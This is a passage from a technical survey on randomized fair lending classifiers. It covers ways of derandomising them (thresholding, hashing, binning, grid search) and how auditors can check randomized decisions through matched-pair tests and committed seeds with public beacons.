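In the division of applicants assumed earlier, 105 of the 200 disputed people belong to group 1 and 95 to group 2, so the groups' exposure to chance is nearly equal, but the algorithm doesn't ensure this. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues describe two classifiers that each accept half of the men and half of the women. The classifiers make the same decision about every man and opposite decisions about every woman. An equal mixture satisfies demographic parity, but half the men are certain to be accepted, the other half are certain to be rejected, and every woman has a 50%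 chance. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggest that this may be fairer than either classifier alone, because all the women get the same chance. But a woman with an excellent record could complain that only women's results depend on luck. Demographic parity can't settle this because it depends only on each group's average.

Without a fairness constraint, large differences in self-consistency between groups seem to be uncommon. Cooper and colleagues rarely found them, and on COMPAS self-consistency was practically identical for the two racial groups. The exception was the Adult data, where predictions were less consistent for men than for women.

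Pursuing parity can change how often each group's answers depend on the choice of model. On German Credit, Dai and colleagues compared other models' answers with those of the most accurate model. In a typical model of similar accuracy, 6.2% of women and 5.1% of men got a different answer. In the model that did most to equalise acceptance rates, 11.6% of women and 3.3% of men did. Women are the smaller group in these data, so changing one woman's answer moves her group's acceptance rate further than changing one man's moves his. Changing an answer in the smaller group also has more effect in the reduction, because it divides each group's penalty by the group's share of the records. On the Adult data, where more men than women were near the decision boundary, pursuing parity instead made the two groups' exposure more equal.

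These figures describe fixed models, and many of the changed answers for women were probably refusals that became acceptances, which few of them would mind. But a mixture of an uncorrected and a corrected classifier would decide by chance exactly those answers on which the two differ. A lender that reports only the gap between groups would not notice if most of the people whose answers depended on chance were in the smaller group, so it should also report how many people in each group have an acceptance probability between 0 and 1.

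### What do people think of random decisions?

Two surveys give quite different impressions. Erdélyi, Erdélyi and Estivill-Castro (2021), in *Randomized Classifiers vs Human Decision-Makers*, argue that people who learn a fixed rule can exploit it, so a trustworthy system may sometimes have to act randomly. They surveyed 53 Australian teachers, 124 Americans online, 17 visitors to a university open day and 13 IT academics, and concluded that people aren't particularly concerned about machines making random decisions. But many of their questions were about automation in general. For example, fewer than 8% of respondents in any group wanted a person to decide credit-card applications without technology.

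The samples were probably skewed towards people who favour machines. The teachers were attending workshops on technology in the classroom, the visitors had just talked to the university's robots, and the online respondents all had graduate degrees.

Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, gave each of 358 American adults one of eight scenarios, such as tumour detection, a tax audit or an airline seat upgrade, in which two equally good models sometimes disagreed. Each participant then made eight choices between randomly paired ways of settling the disagreements. Participants chose a human expert in 79.5% of the pairs that included one, but a random outcome in only 27.9% of the pairs that included it. The only option about as unpopular was giving the undesirable outcome to everyone the models disagreed about. Using the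 original model and ignoring the disagreement was also unpopular, though usually less so than a random outcome.

Participants accepted chance more readily for rewards than for punishments, and when they could suggest their own solution, many proposed a random choice for seat upgrades. That fits the view that lotteries suit scarce goods of modest value. Meyer and colleagues did not ask about loans, and the random choice they offered had no benefit attached, whereas the lender's draw produces parity between groups. People might accept chance more readily if they knew what it was for. The scenarios were also hypothetical, and people who learned that their own result depended on a draw could well object more strongly. Still, the survey is better evidence on this point than that of Erdélyi and colleagues, because participants had to weigh chance against specific alternatives.

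The popular alternative, sending disputed applications to loan officers, is hard to combine with a fairness constraint. Suppose the officers review the 200 disputed applications. The two classifiers already agree on accepting 110 people in group 1 and 90 in group 2, so the officers would have to approve exactly 20 more people from group 2 than from group 1 to reach parity. Judging each case on its merits wouldn't guarantee that difference, and if the officers work to a target, some applicants will get a different answer because of their group.

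## Can the mixture be replaced by one fixed classifier?

A lender that wants neither random draws nor case-by-case review by loan officers can try to replace the mixture with a deterministic classifier that has about the same group-level results. Researchers call this derandomisation. The new classifier can't match the mixture's acceptance probability for each person, because a fixed answer is either yes or no. It only has to match averages, such as each group's acceptance rate, true-positive rate and error rate. Cotter and colleagues framed the problem this way in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* and compared the standard solution with two others.

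### Accepting everyone above one half

The standard solution, thresholding, accepts an applicant if f(x) is above 1/2 and refuses her otherwise. This amounts to a weighted majority vote among the components. In the two-classifier example, h₂ has two thirds of the weight, so thresholding returns h₂. The gap goes from zero to −10 points and the error rate from 14% to 16%. With three components, none of which has half the weight, thresholding produces a new rule that accepts anyone whom at least two of them accept, and the gap of this rule was never measured during training.

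f(x) is the total weight of the components that would accept the applicant, not her probability of repaying. If it were that probability, thresholding would be the right choice, because predicting the more likely outcome minimises errors.

Cotter and colleagues proved that thresholding changes a group's acceptance rate by at most the group's average of min{f(x), 1 − f(x)}. In group 1, 105 of the 500 applicants have an acceptance probability of 1/3 or 2/3, so the limit is 105/500 × 1/3, or 7 percentage points. The actual change is 5 points, from 30% to 25%. Thresholding therefore has little effect on acceptance rates when very few decisions depend on chance. Otherwise it can change them greatly, however many applicants there are. If f(x) were 0.51 for everyone, the mixture would refuse 49% of applicants and thresholding would refuse nobody.

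### Turning a record into a fixed number

Hashing keeps the mixture's comparison between f(x) and a number from 0 to 1, but computes the number from the applicant's record instead of drawing it. The same record then always gets the same answer. The rule accepts an applicant if

f(x) ≥ (2h(π(x)) − 1) / (2k)

Here π(x) is the cluster that contains the record, and the hash function h gives each cluster a whole number from 1 to k. In the simplest version, every distinct record is its own cluster. The right-hand side converts these numbers into k evenly spaced thresholds between 0 and 1. With k = 10 the thresholds are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, and an applicant with f(x) = 1/3 passes at three of the ten, so 1/3 is in effect rounded to 3/10. Cotter and colleagues used 2³² numbers in their experiments, which makes the rounding negligible.

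The lender chooses h at random, once, from a family of functions that is pairwise independent. This means that for any two clusters, every pair of numbers is equally likely, so one applicant's number reveals nothing about another's. A simple way to build such a function is to treat the record as a number, multiply it by a random α₁, add a random α₀, and keep the remainder after dividing by a prime. With the prime 101, α₁ = 47 and α₀ = 5, three neighbouring records get these results:

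| Record | Remainder | Divided by 101 | Answer if f(x) = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 27 | 0.27 | Accepted |
| 38 | 74 | 0.73 | Refused |
| 39 | 20 | 0.20 | Accepted |

At the group level, this works much like a separate draw for each applicant. If the lender's 1,000 applicants all have different records, the standard deviation of the gap is again about 1.3 percentage points. Next week's applicants will have new records and so get new numbers, so the deviations tend to average out over time.

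Cotter and colleagues also proved a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of h, all m averages that the lender cares about change by less than

1/(2k) + √( (m/δ) × Σ_c P(c)² × (1/(2k) + V(c)) )

P(c) is the share of the relevant group in cluster c, and V(c) is the average of f(x)(1 − f(x)) in that cluster. The value of f(x)(1 − f(x)) is zero for someone whose answer is certain and 2/9 for someone with an acceptance probability of 1/3 or 2/3. For two acceptance rates, 95% confidence and a very large k, the guarantee is that each group's rate moves by at most about 6 points among the lender's 1,000 applicants. In a population of 200,000 with the same proportions and no repeated records, the limit is 0.4 points. Thresholding has no such guarantee, because its limit does not change as the number of different records grows.

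### Large blocks of identical records

Hashing fails when many people share a record, and so does every other deterministic rule. Cotter and colleagues proved that for any record x, there is some average on which every deterministic classifier differs from the mixture by at least

P(x) × min{f(x), 1 − f(x)}

The small example by Agarwal and Deshpande is the extreme case. All 400 people in group 1 have the same record and an acceptance probability of 1/2, so the formula gives 50 percentage points.

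Smaller blocks can also matter. Suppose 60 of the 90 people in group 1 whom only h₁ accepts have no credit history, and the lender's software fills in the same default values for all of them. The mixture accepts 20 of the 60 on average. A hashed rule accepts either all 60, which raises group 1's acceptance rate by 8 points, or none, which lowers it by 4. The lender can check for this in advance by listing its most common records and their values of f(x).

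Hashing a customer number together with the features could break up the block. But two people with the same features could then get different answers, so the result would no longer be a deterministic classifier, just another way of storing one random number per person.

When one outcome is clearly more frequent for a common record, the rule in *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) always predicts that outcome. It uses hashing for all other records. This works when a record implies the same chance of repayment in every group. However, the rule is designed to achieve a low error rate in the worst-off group, and it can undo demographic parity. Of the 400 identical people in the small example, 300 would repay, so if the record includes the group, the rule accepts all 400.

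Larsen and colleagues also proved that if the same record can imply different outcomes in different groups, no fast method of derandomisation works in general, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. A mixture can accept half of every group by giving everyone a 50% chance, however many groups there are and however they overlap. A fixed rule has to accept one set of people that contains half of each group, and computer scientists already knew that finding such a set can be extremely hard. The theorem concerns large numbers of groups, so it doesn't rule out a fast method for a lender with only two.

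### Keeping similar applicants together

The main drawback of plain hashing is that it draws arbitrary lines between people who hardly differ, even though it always gives the same record the same answer. In the table of neighbouring records, two applicants with nearly identical records, both with f(x) = 1/3, get different answers under 4/9 of the possible hash functions, just as often as with separate random draws. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (Wu, Chen and Liu, 2022) proves that there are sets of applicants whose acceptance probabilities in the mixture are almost equal, but where hashing gives any two of them opposite answers about half the time.

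The lender could instead draw one cut-off u between 0 and 1 and use it for everyone. Two applicants then get different answers with probability |f(x) − f(x′)|, so people with equal acceptance probabilities always get the same answer. Wu and colleagues proved that no method preserves similar treatment better. But every group's acceptance rate now depends on a single draw. In the lender's case, the gap is +6, −10 or +4 points, each with probability 1/3, as with the accidental fixed seed described earlier.

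The lender can compromise between the two by sorting similar records into clusters before hashing, so that everyone in a cluster gets the same number. With fewer clusters, fewer similar applicants are split between clusters, but each cluster's number affects more people. If group 1 is spread evenly over 25 clusters, the standard deviation of its acceptance rate can be as high as 4.3 percentage points. This limit halves each time the number of clusters quadruples, to 2.2 points with 100 clusters and 1.1 with 400.

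The lender also has to decide what counts as similar. Cotter and colleagues point out that people in different clusters should be different enough to justify treating them differently, and no formula can determine whether they are.

Their third method, variable binning, needs fewer borders for the same accuracy. It assigns each applicant to one component instead of comparing f(x) with a number. Suppose one cluster contains everyone who earns between $30,000 and $36,000. The lender uses h₁ for the lowest third of that range, up to $32,000, and h₂ for the rest. In the next cluster, from $36,000 to $42,000, it uses h₁ up to $38,000 and h₂ above that. If incomes are spread fairly evenly, each component handles roughly its share of every cluster.

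The full method also shifts the bins by a random amount in each cluster, so that the lowest earners don't always face h₁. Before the lender fixes the shifts, every applicant has exactly the same chance of facing each component as under the mixture. The guarantee is the one for hashing without the terms that contain k.

### How the methods did on real data

Cotter and colleagues tested the three methods on six data sets. They trained linear models to have high true-positive rates at four false-positive rates, and required the protected group's rates to stay within 1 percentage point of the overall rates. This produced 24 constraints, but the mixtures had only three to five components. The table shows how results on the training data changed when each method replaced the mixture, giving the change in the sum of the four true-positive rates, followed in brackets by the largest change in the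 fairness measure.

| Data set | Components | Thresholding | Hashing | Variable binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 4 | 0.007 (0.01) | 0.001 (0.00) | 0.002 (0.00) |
| COMPAS | 5 | 0.002 (0.01) | 0.001 (0.01) | 0.001 (0.01) |
| Law School | 5 | 0.118 (0.12) | 0.004 (0.01) | 0.000 (0.01) |
| Adult income | 3 | 0.002 (0.04) | 0.005 (0.01) | 0.000 (0.01) |
| Wikipedia comments | 4 | 0.025 (0.04) | 0.000 (0.01) | 0.014 (0.01) |
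| Business listings | 3 | 0.015 (0.02) | 0.000 (0.01) | 0.000 (0.01) |

On the Law School data, thresholding changed the sum by 0.118, or about 3 percentage points for each of the four rates, and the fairness measure by 12 points. Hashing changed the sum by 0.004 and binning by less than 0.001. On test data, thresholding changed the sum by 0.099, and the other two methods changed it by 0.001 or less.

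On COMPAS, though, thresholding came about as close to the mixture as the other methods did, and it preserved fairness better on the test data, with a change of less than 0.01, compared with 0.03 for hashing and 0.02 for binning. A lender can try thresholding first, since checking it takes little effort.

Binning used 25 clusters in these tests, while hashing treated nearly every distinct record as its own cluster. When Cotter and colleagues gave both methods the same number of bins, binning usually stayed closer to the mixture. This suggests that a lender can get accurate group rates with fairly few arbitrary borders between clusters.

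The evidence is weaker for scores than for yes-or-no answers. In a second experiment, the models predicted a number, and the distribution of predictions had to match across groups. Cotter and colleagues describe hashing and binning as comparable on most data sets, but on the Wikipedia comments, binning changed the fairness measure by 0.18 on test data, while hashing changed it by 0.01.

### Hashing with an agreed measure of distance

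Wu and colleagues designed a method that preserves similar treatment without fixed clusters. It uses locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts records into buckets at random so that the probability that two records land in different buckets equals their distance, on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary hash function then gives each bucket a number, and the rule accepts an applicant if f(x) is at least that number divided by k.

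Suppose two applicants are at a distance of 0.05 and both have f(x) = 1/3. They share a bucket with probability 0.95, in which case they get the same number and the same answer. Otherwise, their answers differ with probability 4/9. The overall probability of different answers is 0.05 × 4/9, or about 2%, compared with 44% for plain hashing.

For the general result, suppose the mixture's acceptance probabilities for any two people differ by at most α × distance + β. Wu and colleagues proved that, over the random choice of hash functions, the probability of different answers is at most

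(α + ½) × distance + β + ε,

where ε is a rounding error that shrinks as k grows.

Once the lender has fixed the functions, though, some close pairs will be on opposite sides of a border. A second theorem limits how many. With α = 1, β = 0 and k = 500, there is at least a 75% chance that the chosen rule gives the same answer to at least 76% of all pairs within a distance of 0.05. Typical results may be much better than this worst-case guarantee, but it still allows many close pairs to get different answers.

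The method treats similar people only as well as the mixture does. Two applicants on either side of h₂'s cut-off can have acceptance probabilities that differ by 2/3, and they then get different answers two thirds of the time, whichever buckets they land in. Wu and colleagues proved that if the features can vary continuously, any fixed rule that doesn't give everyone the same answer will give different answers to some applicants who are arbitrarily similar.

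Group results depend on how evenly the buckets divide the applicants. The limit on the variance of an acceptance rate is proportional to the average share of people in the fullest bucket. This limit holds for any population, so a lender can apply it to each group separately. But if a small group's members have similar records, most of them may fall into a few buckets, which makes the guarantee much weaker for that group. Wu and colleagues leave finding a distance measure that also protects group fairness to future work.

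The lender must first choose that measure. Locality-sensitive hashing exists for many common measures, including straight-line distance, but not for all. The measure can also use different features from those used for prediction. For example, a lender could measure similarity by income and debts alone, so that a difference in postcode would never put two applicants into different buckets.

### Choosing one classifier outright

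All the methods so far usually require the lender to keep several components running. Keeping only one classifier would be simpler, but this works only if training has produced one that is fair enough on its own. In the two-classifier example, the lender would have to choose between a gap of +20 points and a gap of −10.

Larsen and colleagues give an even worse case, with ten groups and ten classifiers. Each classifier is wrong about everyone in a different group and right about everyone else. An equal mixture has an error rate of 10% in every group, but replacing it with any one of the classifiers raises the error rate to 100% for one group.

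The lender can measure the error rate and the gap after every training round, then keep the most accurate classifier whose gap is within the tolerance. The theorems cover only the average over all rounds, so they don't guarantee that such a classifier exists. According to *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023), researchers often use a single classifier anyway, either the last one or the best one that meets the constraints, and often get good results. Choosing the best one is safer, because the classifiers don't improve steadily and the last may be worse than earlier ones.

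In experiments by Cotter and colleagues, the classifier from the best single round violated the constraints much more than the mixture did. On the Law School data, a hashed rule was much closer to the mixture.

*Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro, 2024) offers a theoretical explanation for why one classifier is often enough. It shows that a single model trained with the best multipliers violates the constraints less when the family of models is richer. A flexible family contains many models between h₁ and h₂, so the jump from one to the other can become a series of small steps. The experiments in *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (2025) fit this explanation, since training by small gradient steps produced single models that met the constraints and performed well. The linear models that Cotter and colleagues used are much less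 flexible, which may be why their best rounds did poorly.

### Grid search

Agarwal and colleagues proposed grid search as a more systematic way to find a single classifier. It trains one classifier for each of a range of Lagrange multipliers, and the lender picks the one whose compromise it prefers. This doesn't require solving a game, and each classifier takes one call to the base learner.

For demographic parity with two groups, the lender has to vary only one number, because the surcharges on accepting members of each group, δ₁ and δ₂, always satisfy p₁δ₁ + p₂δ₂ = 0, where p₁ and p₂ are the groups' shares of the records. If group 1 makes up 80% of the records and its surcharge is 0.1, group 2's must be −0.4. Under equalized odds, the lender has to vary two numbers, one for repayers and one for defaulters.

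In the 2018 experiments, grid search sometimes failed to reach the lowest disparities on the training data, but its results on test data very closely matched those of the mixture. This comparison slightly overstates how well single classifiers perform, because Agarwal and colleagues drew the test results for both methods as curves that join classifiers with straight lines, and a lender can only achieve the results between two classifiers by mixing them.

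The cost rises very quickly with the number of groups. If the lender tries 20 values of each number, the training runs add up as follows:

| | Numbers to vary | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups, demographic parity | 1 | 20 |
| Two groups, equalized odds | 2 | 400 |
| Four groups, demographic parity | 3 | 8,000 |
| Four groups, equalized odds | 6 | 64 million |

Agarwal and colleagues judged that grid search would take too much computation on the version of the Adult data with four groups. Like the full algorithm, grid search with an exact base learner would miss h₃, the single classifier with a gap of zero and an error rate of 15%.

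### Grid search on 300,000 loan applications

The loan study by Dudík and colleagues shows how well a single classifier can do in favourable conditions. The data covered more than 300,000 applications with 121 features each, and 8% of the applicants had defaulted. They trained an ensemble of 100 decision trees on 70% of the records and tested it on the rest. They assumed that approving a defaulter costs 11.5 times as much as refusing a good borrower. Because good borrowers outnumber defaulters by about the same ratio, the weighted error rate is the average of the share of good borrowers refused and the share of defaulters approved.

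| | Original model | Separate cut-offs for men and women | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who would repay, refused | 27% | 31% | 32% |
| Men who would repay, refused | 35% | 31% | 33% |
| Women who would default, approved | 37% | 34% | 32% |
| Men who would default, approved | 31% | 35% | 33% |
| Equalized-odds difference | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Weighted error rate | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

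Grid search cut the equalized-odds difference, the larger of the two gaps between men and women, from 0.08 to 0.01 without changing the weighted error rate. Separate cut-offs for men and women did about as well, but the lender would need to know each applicant's sex when deciding. Moving the original model's single cut-off did much worse, because reducing the difference even to 0.04 raised the weighted error rate to 0.40.

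The total cost stayed the same, but some borrowers gained and others lost. Among women who would repay, the refusal rate rose by 5 points, while among men who would repay it fell by 2. Overall, the lender refused 32% of good borrowers, up from 30%, and made up for this by approving fewer defaulters. The gap between the two groups narrowed mainly because the model became stricter with women, which a lender would not see if it reported only the gap and the total cost.

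The final difference of 0.01, or 1 percentage point, has a margin of error of about 2 points, mostly because defaulters are rare, so the true figure could be as high as 3 points. A lender that chooses the best of many candidates on its test data should also expect a slightly larger difference among new applicants. Even 3 points would be a large improvement on 8. The study had two groups, a great deal of data and a flexible base learner, which are the conditions where theory suggests a single classifier should work. It provides little evidence about whether one would work for a small lender with six groups and a linear model.

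### Rules that are almost deterministic already

*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, the 2026 paper on decisions with several possible answers, describes two ways to get a fixed rule. For its training-based method, the lender averages the multipliers over all rounds, then trains once more with them fixed at that average. This can fail if two very different classifiers are nearly tied. In the simplified run with h₁ and h₂, the multiplier cycles through 0.19, 0.23 and 0.21, which average 0.21. Training at 0.21 returns h₂, which has a gap of −10 points.

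The post-processing method randomizes only when a person's possible answers have nearly tied adjusted scores, so always taking the highest-scoring answer usually changes little. It can change more when a large block of people have such near-ties. If the smoothed rule accepts people in that block 73% of the time and the block makes up a tenth of a group, always accepting them raises the group's acceptance rate by 2.7 percentage points.

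The paper proves that smoothing adds at most τ × log m to the error rate, where τ is the smoothing setting and m is the number of possible answers. With τ = 0.01 and four answers, that is about 1.4 percentage points. A smaller τ lowers this limit and makes the rule less random, but other terms in the guarantee grow in proportion to 1/τ, so the same guarantee requires more data.

The paper tested both methods on four data sets, three of which had at least four possible answers, and reported better trade-offs between accuracy and fairness than rival methods achieved. It left out the original reduction because that algorithm handles only yes-or-no decisions. The paper also applied post-processing after the training-based method, as a lender might to reduce a single classifier's remaining gap, but the combination generally did no better than the stronger of the two methods alone.

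### The options side by side

The gaps in this table are for the lender's 1,000 applicants and assume that they all have different records.

| Method | Gap for h₁ and h₂ | Two very similar applicants | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholding at 1/2 | −10 points | Same answer, except at a cut-off | Can shift group rates a long way |
| One random cut-off on f(x) | +6, −10 or +4 points | Same answer if f(x) is equal | Everything depends on one draw |
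| Plain hashing | Usually within 3 points of zero | Often different answers if f(x) is between 0 and 1 | Trivial changes to a record can change the answer |
| Clustering and hashing | Near zero only with many clusters | Same answer within a cluster if f(x) is equal | Someone has to define and defend the clusters |
| Variable binning | Near zero with fewer clusters than hashing needs | Same component within a bin | Less reliable for numerical scores |
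| Locality-sensitive hashing | Near zero if no bucket is very full | Usually the same answer if f(x) is equal | Needs an agreed measure of distance |
| Best round or grid search | +20 or −10 points | Same answer, except at a cut-off | A fair enough classifier may not exist, and a grid is too costly for many groups |
| Highest adjusted score | Depends on the estimated probabilities | Same answer, except near a tie | Needs good estimates and few large blocks of near-ties |

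## Can an auditor check a system that decides partly by chance?

An auditor of the lender's mixture needs to check whether the groups have equal acceptance rates, whether the lender decided a particular application by its stated rule, and whether the draw was actually random. A lender can pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, if an employee rigs the draw for a few friends, the groups' acceptance rates will hardly change.

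The answers also depend on what the auditor can see. In a black-box audit, she sees only the applicants' features and the decisions. In a white-box audit, she also sees the component classifiers and their weights.

### Are the acceptance rates equal?

An auditor with white-box access can compute f(x) for every applicant in a file and average it over each group, without any random draws. In the lender's file of 1,000 applicants, the average is 30% for both groups, so the expected gap on this file is zero. The calculation takes a few lines of code with Fairlearn.

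The auditor shouldn't take the lender's tolerance setting as evidence of the gap. According to Fairlearn's documentation, a mixture can violate its constraint by up to twice the sum of the tolerance and a second number, which measures how far the algorithm was from equilibrium when it stopped.

The lender's actual decisions depend on random draws, so the actual gap in acceptance rates between the groups varies around the expected gap. Suppose the expected gap is zero and 20% of each group have an acceptance probability of 1/3 or 2/3. With 50 people per group, the draws decide 20 outcomes in total, and the standard deviation of the gap is √(20 × 2/9)/50, or 4.2 percentage points.

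| People in each group | Standard deviation of the gap | Chance of a gap above 5 points in either direction |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.2 points | 24% |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 6.5% |
| 200 | 2.1 points | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | Less than one in a million |

An auditor who has only the decisions of a small branch could therefore report a breach of a 5-point limit about a quarter of the time, even though the mixture's expected gap is zero. An audit report should give both the expected rates, which describe the rule, and the realised rates, which describe what happened to the applicants, and label each.

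Auditors often work from a random sample of applicants instead of a fixed file. In that case a mixture is no harder to audit than a deterministic classifier, provided that the lender draws separately for each person and the auditor records one decision each. A randomly chosen member of group 1 gets a yes with probability 0.3, whether the lender accepts a fixed 30% of the group or uses a mixture that accepts 30% on average. The variance of that single decision is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 in both cases. For any acceptance rate p,

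p(1 − p) = average of f(x)(1 − f(x)) + variance of f(x)

The first term on the right comes from the draw and the second from the choice of people. In group 1 they are 0.047 and 0.163. With a deterministic classifier, the full 0.21 comes from the choice of people. With 500 people sampled from each group, the 95% margin of error for the gap is about 5.7 points for either kind of classifier. A white-box auditor can reduce the margin for the mixture to about 5.0 points by averaging f(x) instead of the decisions.

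This equivalence fails if applicants share a draw. If the lender draws one component each Monday and uses it all week, a sample from that week will show a gap near +20 or −10 points, however many people it includes.

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) describes a test that needs only the decisions and lets the auditor check the results as they arrive. The auditor starts with an imaginary sum of money and repeatedly bets on which group will get favorable decisions more often. If the two groups' rates are equal, the probability that the money ever grows twentyfold is at most 5%, so the auditor can stop and declare a violation as soon as it does. Because the argument concerns average rates, the test should work on a mixture that draws a classifier separately for each decision.

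Other methods assume a fixed rule. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) models the system as a function that gives each record one answer, and its verdict applies to a particular pool of records. If an auditor queried a mixture once for each of 100 people and treated the answers as fixed, her error rate would be the 24% shown in the table.

### How many queries does one applicant take?

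To learn how a deterministic classifier treats a particular applicant, the auditor needs a single query. With a mixture, one yes shows only that f(x) is above zero. If she wants to estimate f(x) to within t, with probability at least 1 − δ, Hoeffding's inequality says that this many queries are enough:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

For t = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives 185 queries. Halving the error to 0.05 takes 738, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 18,445. The formula is conservative, but even a normal approximation gives about 97 queries for an error of 0.1 in the worst case, which is still far more than one.

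Finding out whether chance plays any part takes fewer queries. If f(x) is 1/3, eight queries have a better than 95% chance of producing both a yes and a no. But if the only component that accepts the applicant has a weight of 0.01, the auditor needs 299 queries to have a 95% chance of seeing both.

Repeated testing doesn't work if the lender stores each person's random number to stop people from reapplying until they succeed. Every repetition then gives the same answer, so the mixture looks deterministic from outside. The protection is worth keeping, so the lender should give the auditor a separate test version that makes fresh draws. Better still, it can give her the components, so that she can find f(x) by running each one once.

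### Testing matched pairs

A common test for discrimination submits two applications that are identical except for the protected attribute. If the classifier is deterministic, one pair with different answers proves that the attribute mattered. But with the lender's mixture, two identical applicants who each have a 1/3 chance of acceptance get different answers 4/9 of the time.

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, worked out how to read such results while studying AI agents that make clinical decisions. If the two versions of an application have acceptance probabilities p and q, the probability of different answers is

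½ × [2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)²

The part in square brackets is the sum of the rates at which each version would get different answers if the auditor submitted it twice. The attribute's effect appears only as a square, so even a large effect is easy to miss. If the auditor submits 90 pairs in which one version has a probability of 1/3 and the other 2/3, an average of 50 pairs get different answers, compared with 40 if both versions had a probability of 1/3.

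The direction of the differences is much more informative. Of those 50 pairs, about 40 favour the version with the higher probability and 10 favour the other. Without an effect, the 40 pairs would split about 20 to 20. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore recommend a signed test, which needs only one draw per application as long as there are many independent pairs. The test can miss effects that help some applicants and harm others equally. To measure the effect on one applicant, the auditor still has to run both versions many times.

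Repeated runs of the same system can disagree considerably. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran the same 16 invented patient cases ten times through one agent, 8.7% of the paired answers differed. Across six models, the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026), changing a personal attribute altered 10.88% of one model's assessments of call-centre workers, and rerunning the model without any change altered 9.00%. The difference is only 1.88 percentage points, but if these were yes-or-no answers and the attribute shifted every probability by the same amount, that shift would be about √0.0188, or 14 percentage points.

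An auditor with access to the random numbers can avoid most of this noise. *Position* (2026), which deals with generative models, recommends controlling the seeds in paired tests. In the lender's case, the auditor would run both versions of an application with the same random number u. The answers then differ with probability |p − q|, which is zero if the attribute has no effect and 1/3 in the example above.

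An auditor who repeats each application and takes the majority answer is testing a different rule. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that a majority vote over five draws removed 39% of their agent's self-disagreement, and they warn that voting changes the policy under audit. In the lender's case, a majority vote over five draws would accept someone with f(x) = 2/3 about 79% of the time and someone with f(x) = 1/3 about 21% of the time. With the division of applicants assumed earlier, the auditor would report an expected gap of −3.7 points, although the mixture's expected gap is zero.

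### Why an unrecorded draw makes a decision uncheckable

Suppose an applicant with f(x) = 2/3 complains that an employee refused her out of spite, and the lender replies that the random draw went against her. If the lender kept no record of the draw, nobody can show otherwise, because the mixture refuses such applicants a third of the time.

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) describes a general problem with randomised decisions. Any outcome that some value of the random number could have produced counts as valid, however unlikely. The paper lists several ways to exploit this. A dishonest decision-maker can choose the "random" value directly, or rerun the program until it gives the desired answer, which a computer can do thousands of times in minutes. Someone who can predict the next few random values can also reorder the applications so that a favoured person gets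 a favourable value.

A white-box auditor can still check some of the lender's decisions. The two components agree on 800 of the 1,000 applicants, so any decision that differs from their answer is an error or an override. For the other 200, either decision is consistent with the rule.

Cooper went further in a chapter of a 2024 dissertation, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness*, arguing that non-deterministic code is lawless because one program can produce many outcomes. Recording the random number drawn for each decision answers much of this objection, since the program, the applicant's record and that number together determine a single outcome.

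An auditor can compare the results of past draws with the stated probabilities, but statistics alone will reveal only large or crude manipulation. Alpay and Sarıoglu (2026), in *Auditing Combinatorial Randomness from Finite Transcripts*, tested 1,956 draws of the EuroMillions lottery and found nothing suspicious. They also showed that such a result can prove little. They simulated a lottery in which 4% of draws returned a ready-made block of five numbers. A test that counted how often each number came up flagged a problem 5% of the time, the same rate as for a lottery without the fault. A test that looked at pairs of numbers detected the fault 64% of the time. An auditor therefore has to decide which kind of manipulation to test for.

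Their method of testing for a specific pattern, which also uses Hoeffding's inequality, indicates how many decisions an auditor needs. If dishonest draws raise the acceptance rate among disputed applicants by 10 percentage points, and the auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, 738 disputed decisions are enough to guarantee a 95% chance of detection. The lender makes that many in about four weeks. But if an insider turns three refusals into loans each week, the rate rises by only 1.5 points, and the same guarantee requires about 33,000 disputed decisions, which would take more than three years to collect.

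A draw can also select cases at the right rate and still be predictable. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, asked language models to pick about 1% of customer requests at random for human review. In one test with 1,008 new requests, a model picked 17, all from the 18 requests whose identification numbers fell in the lowest 1% of the possible range. Anyone who knew the pattern and could choose their number could have avoided review. When the researchers supplied a random number with each request, the models followed it almost without exception. This supports making the draw in ordinary, trusted code.

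### Committing to the draw in advance

Kroll and colleagues propose making randomised decisions reproducible. The program computes all its "random" numbers from one recorded seed, so anyone with the seed, the program and the applicant's record can rerun the decision and get the same answer.

The auditor must also know that the lender didn't pick the seed to suit itself. Kroll and colleagues use a cryptographic commitment for this. The lender publishes a short code computed from a file. The code doesn't reveal the file, but the lender can later release the file and prove that it hasn't changed. A commitment shows when the lender fixed its choice but not that the choice was random, so Kroll and colleagues also mix in a value that the lender doesn't control.

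For the lender, the procedure could work like this:

1. Before a round of applications opens, the lender publishes commitments to the components, the weights, the program and a secret random value.
2. When applications close, it publishes a commitment to the list of applicants and their features.
3. It then waits for a new value from a public source of random numbers, known as a beacon. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs one that publishes a value every few minutes.
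4. A fixed formula combines the secret value, the beacon value and an identifier that the lender can't change, such as a national identification number, into a number u for each applicant.
5. The lender accepts the applicant if f(x) is at least u.
6. In an audit, the lender opens the commitments, and the auditor recomputes u and the decision.

The lender can't choose a favourable secret value in step 1, because it doesn't yet know the beacon value. It can't gain by reordering the applications either, because each number depends on the person, not on her place in the file. The secret value also protects the draw if someone influences the beacon. If applicants distrust every official source, the lender can let each add her own number on the application form.

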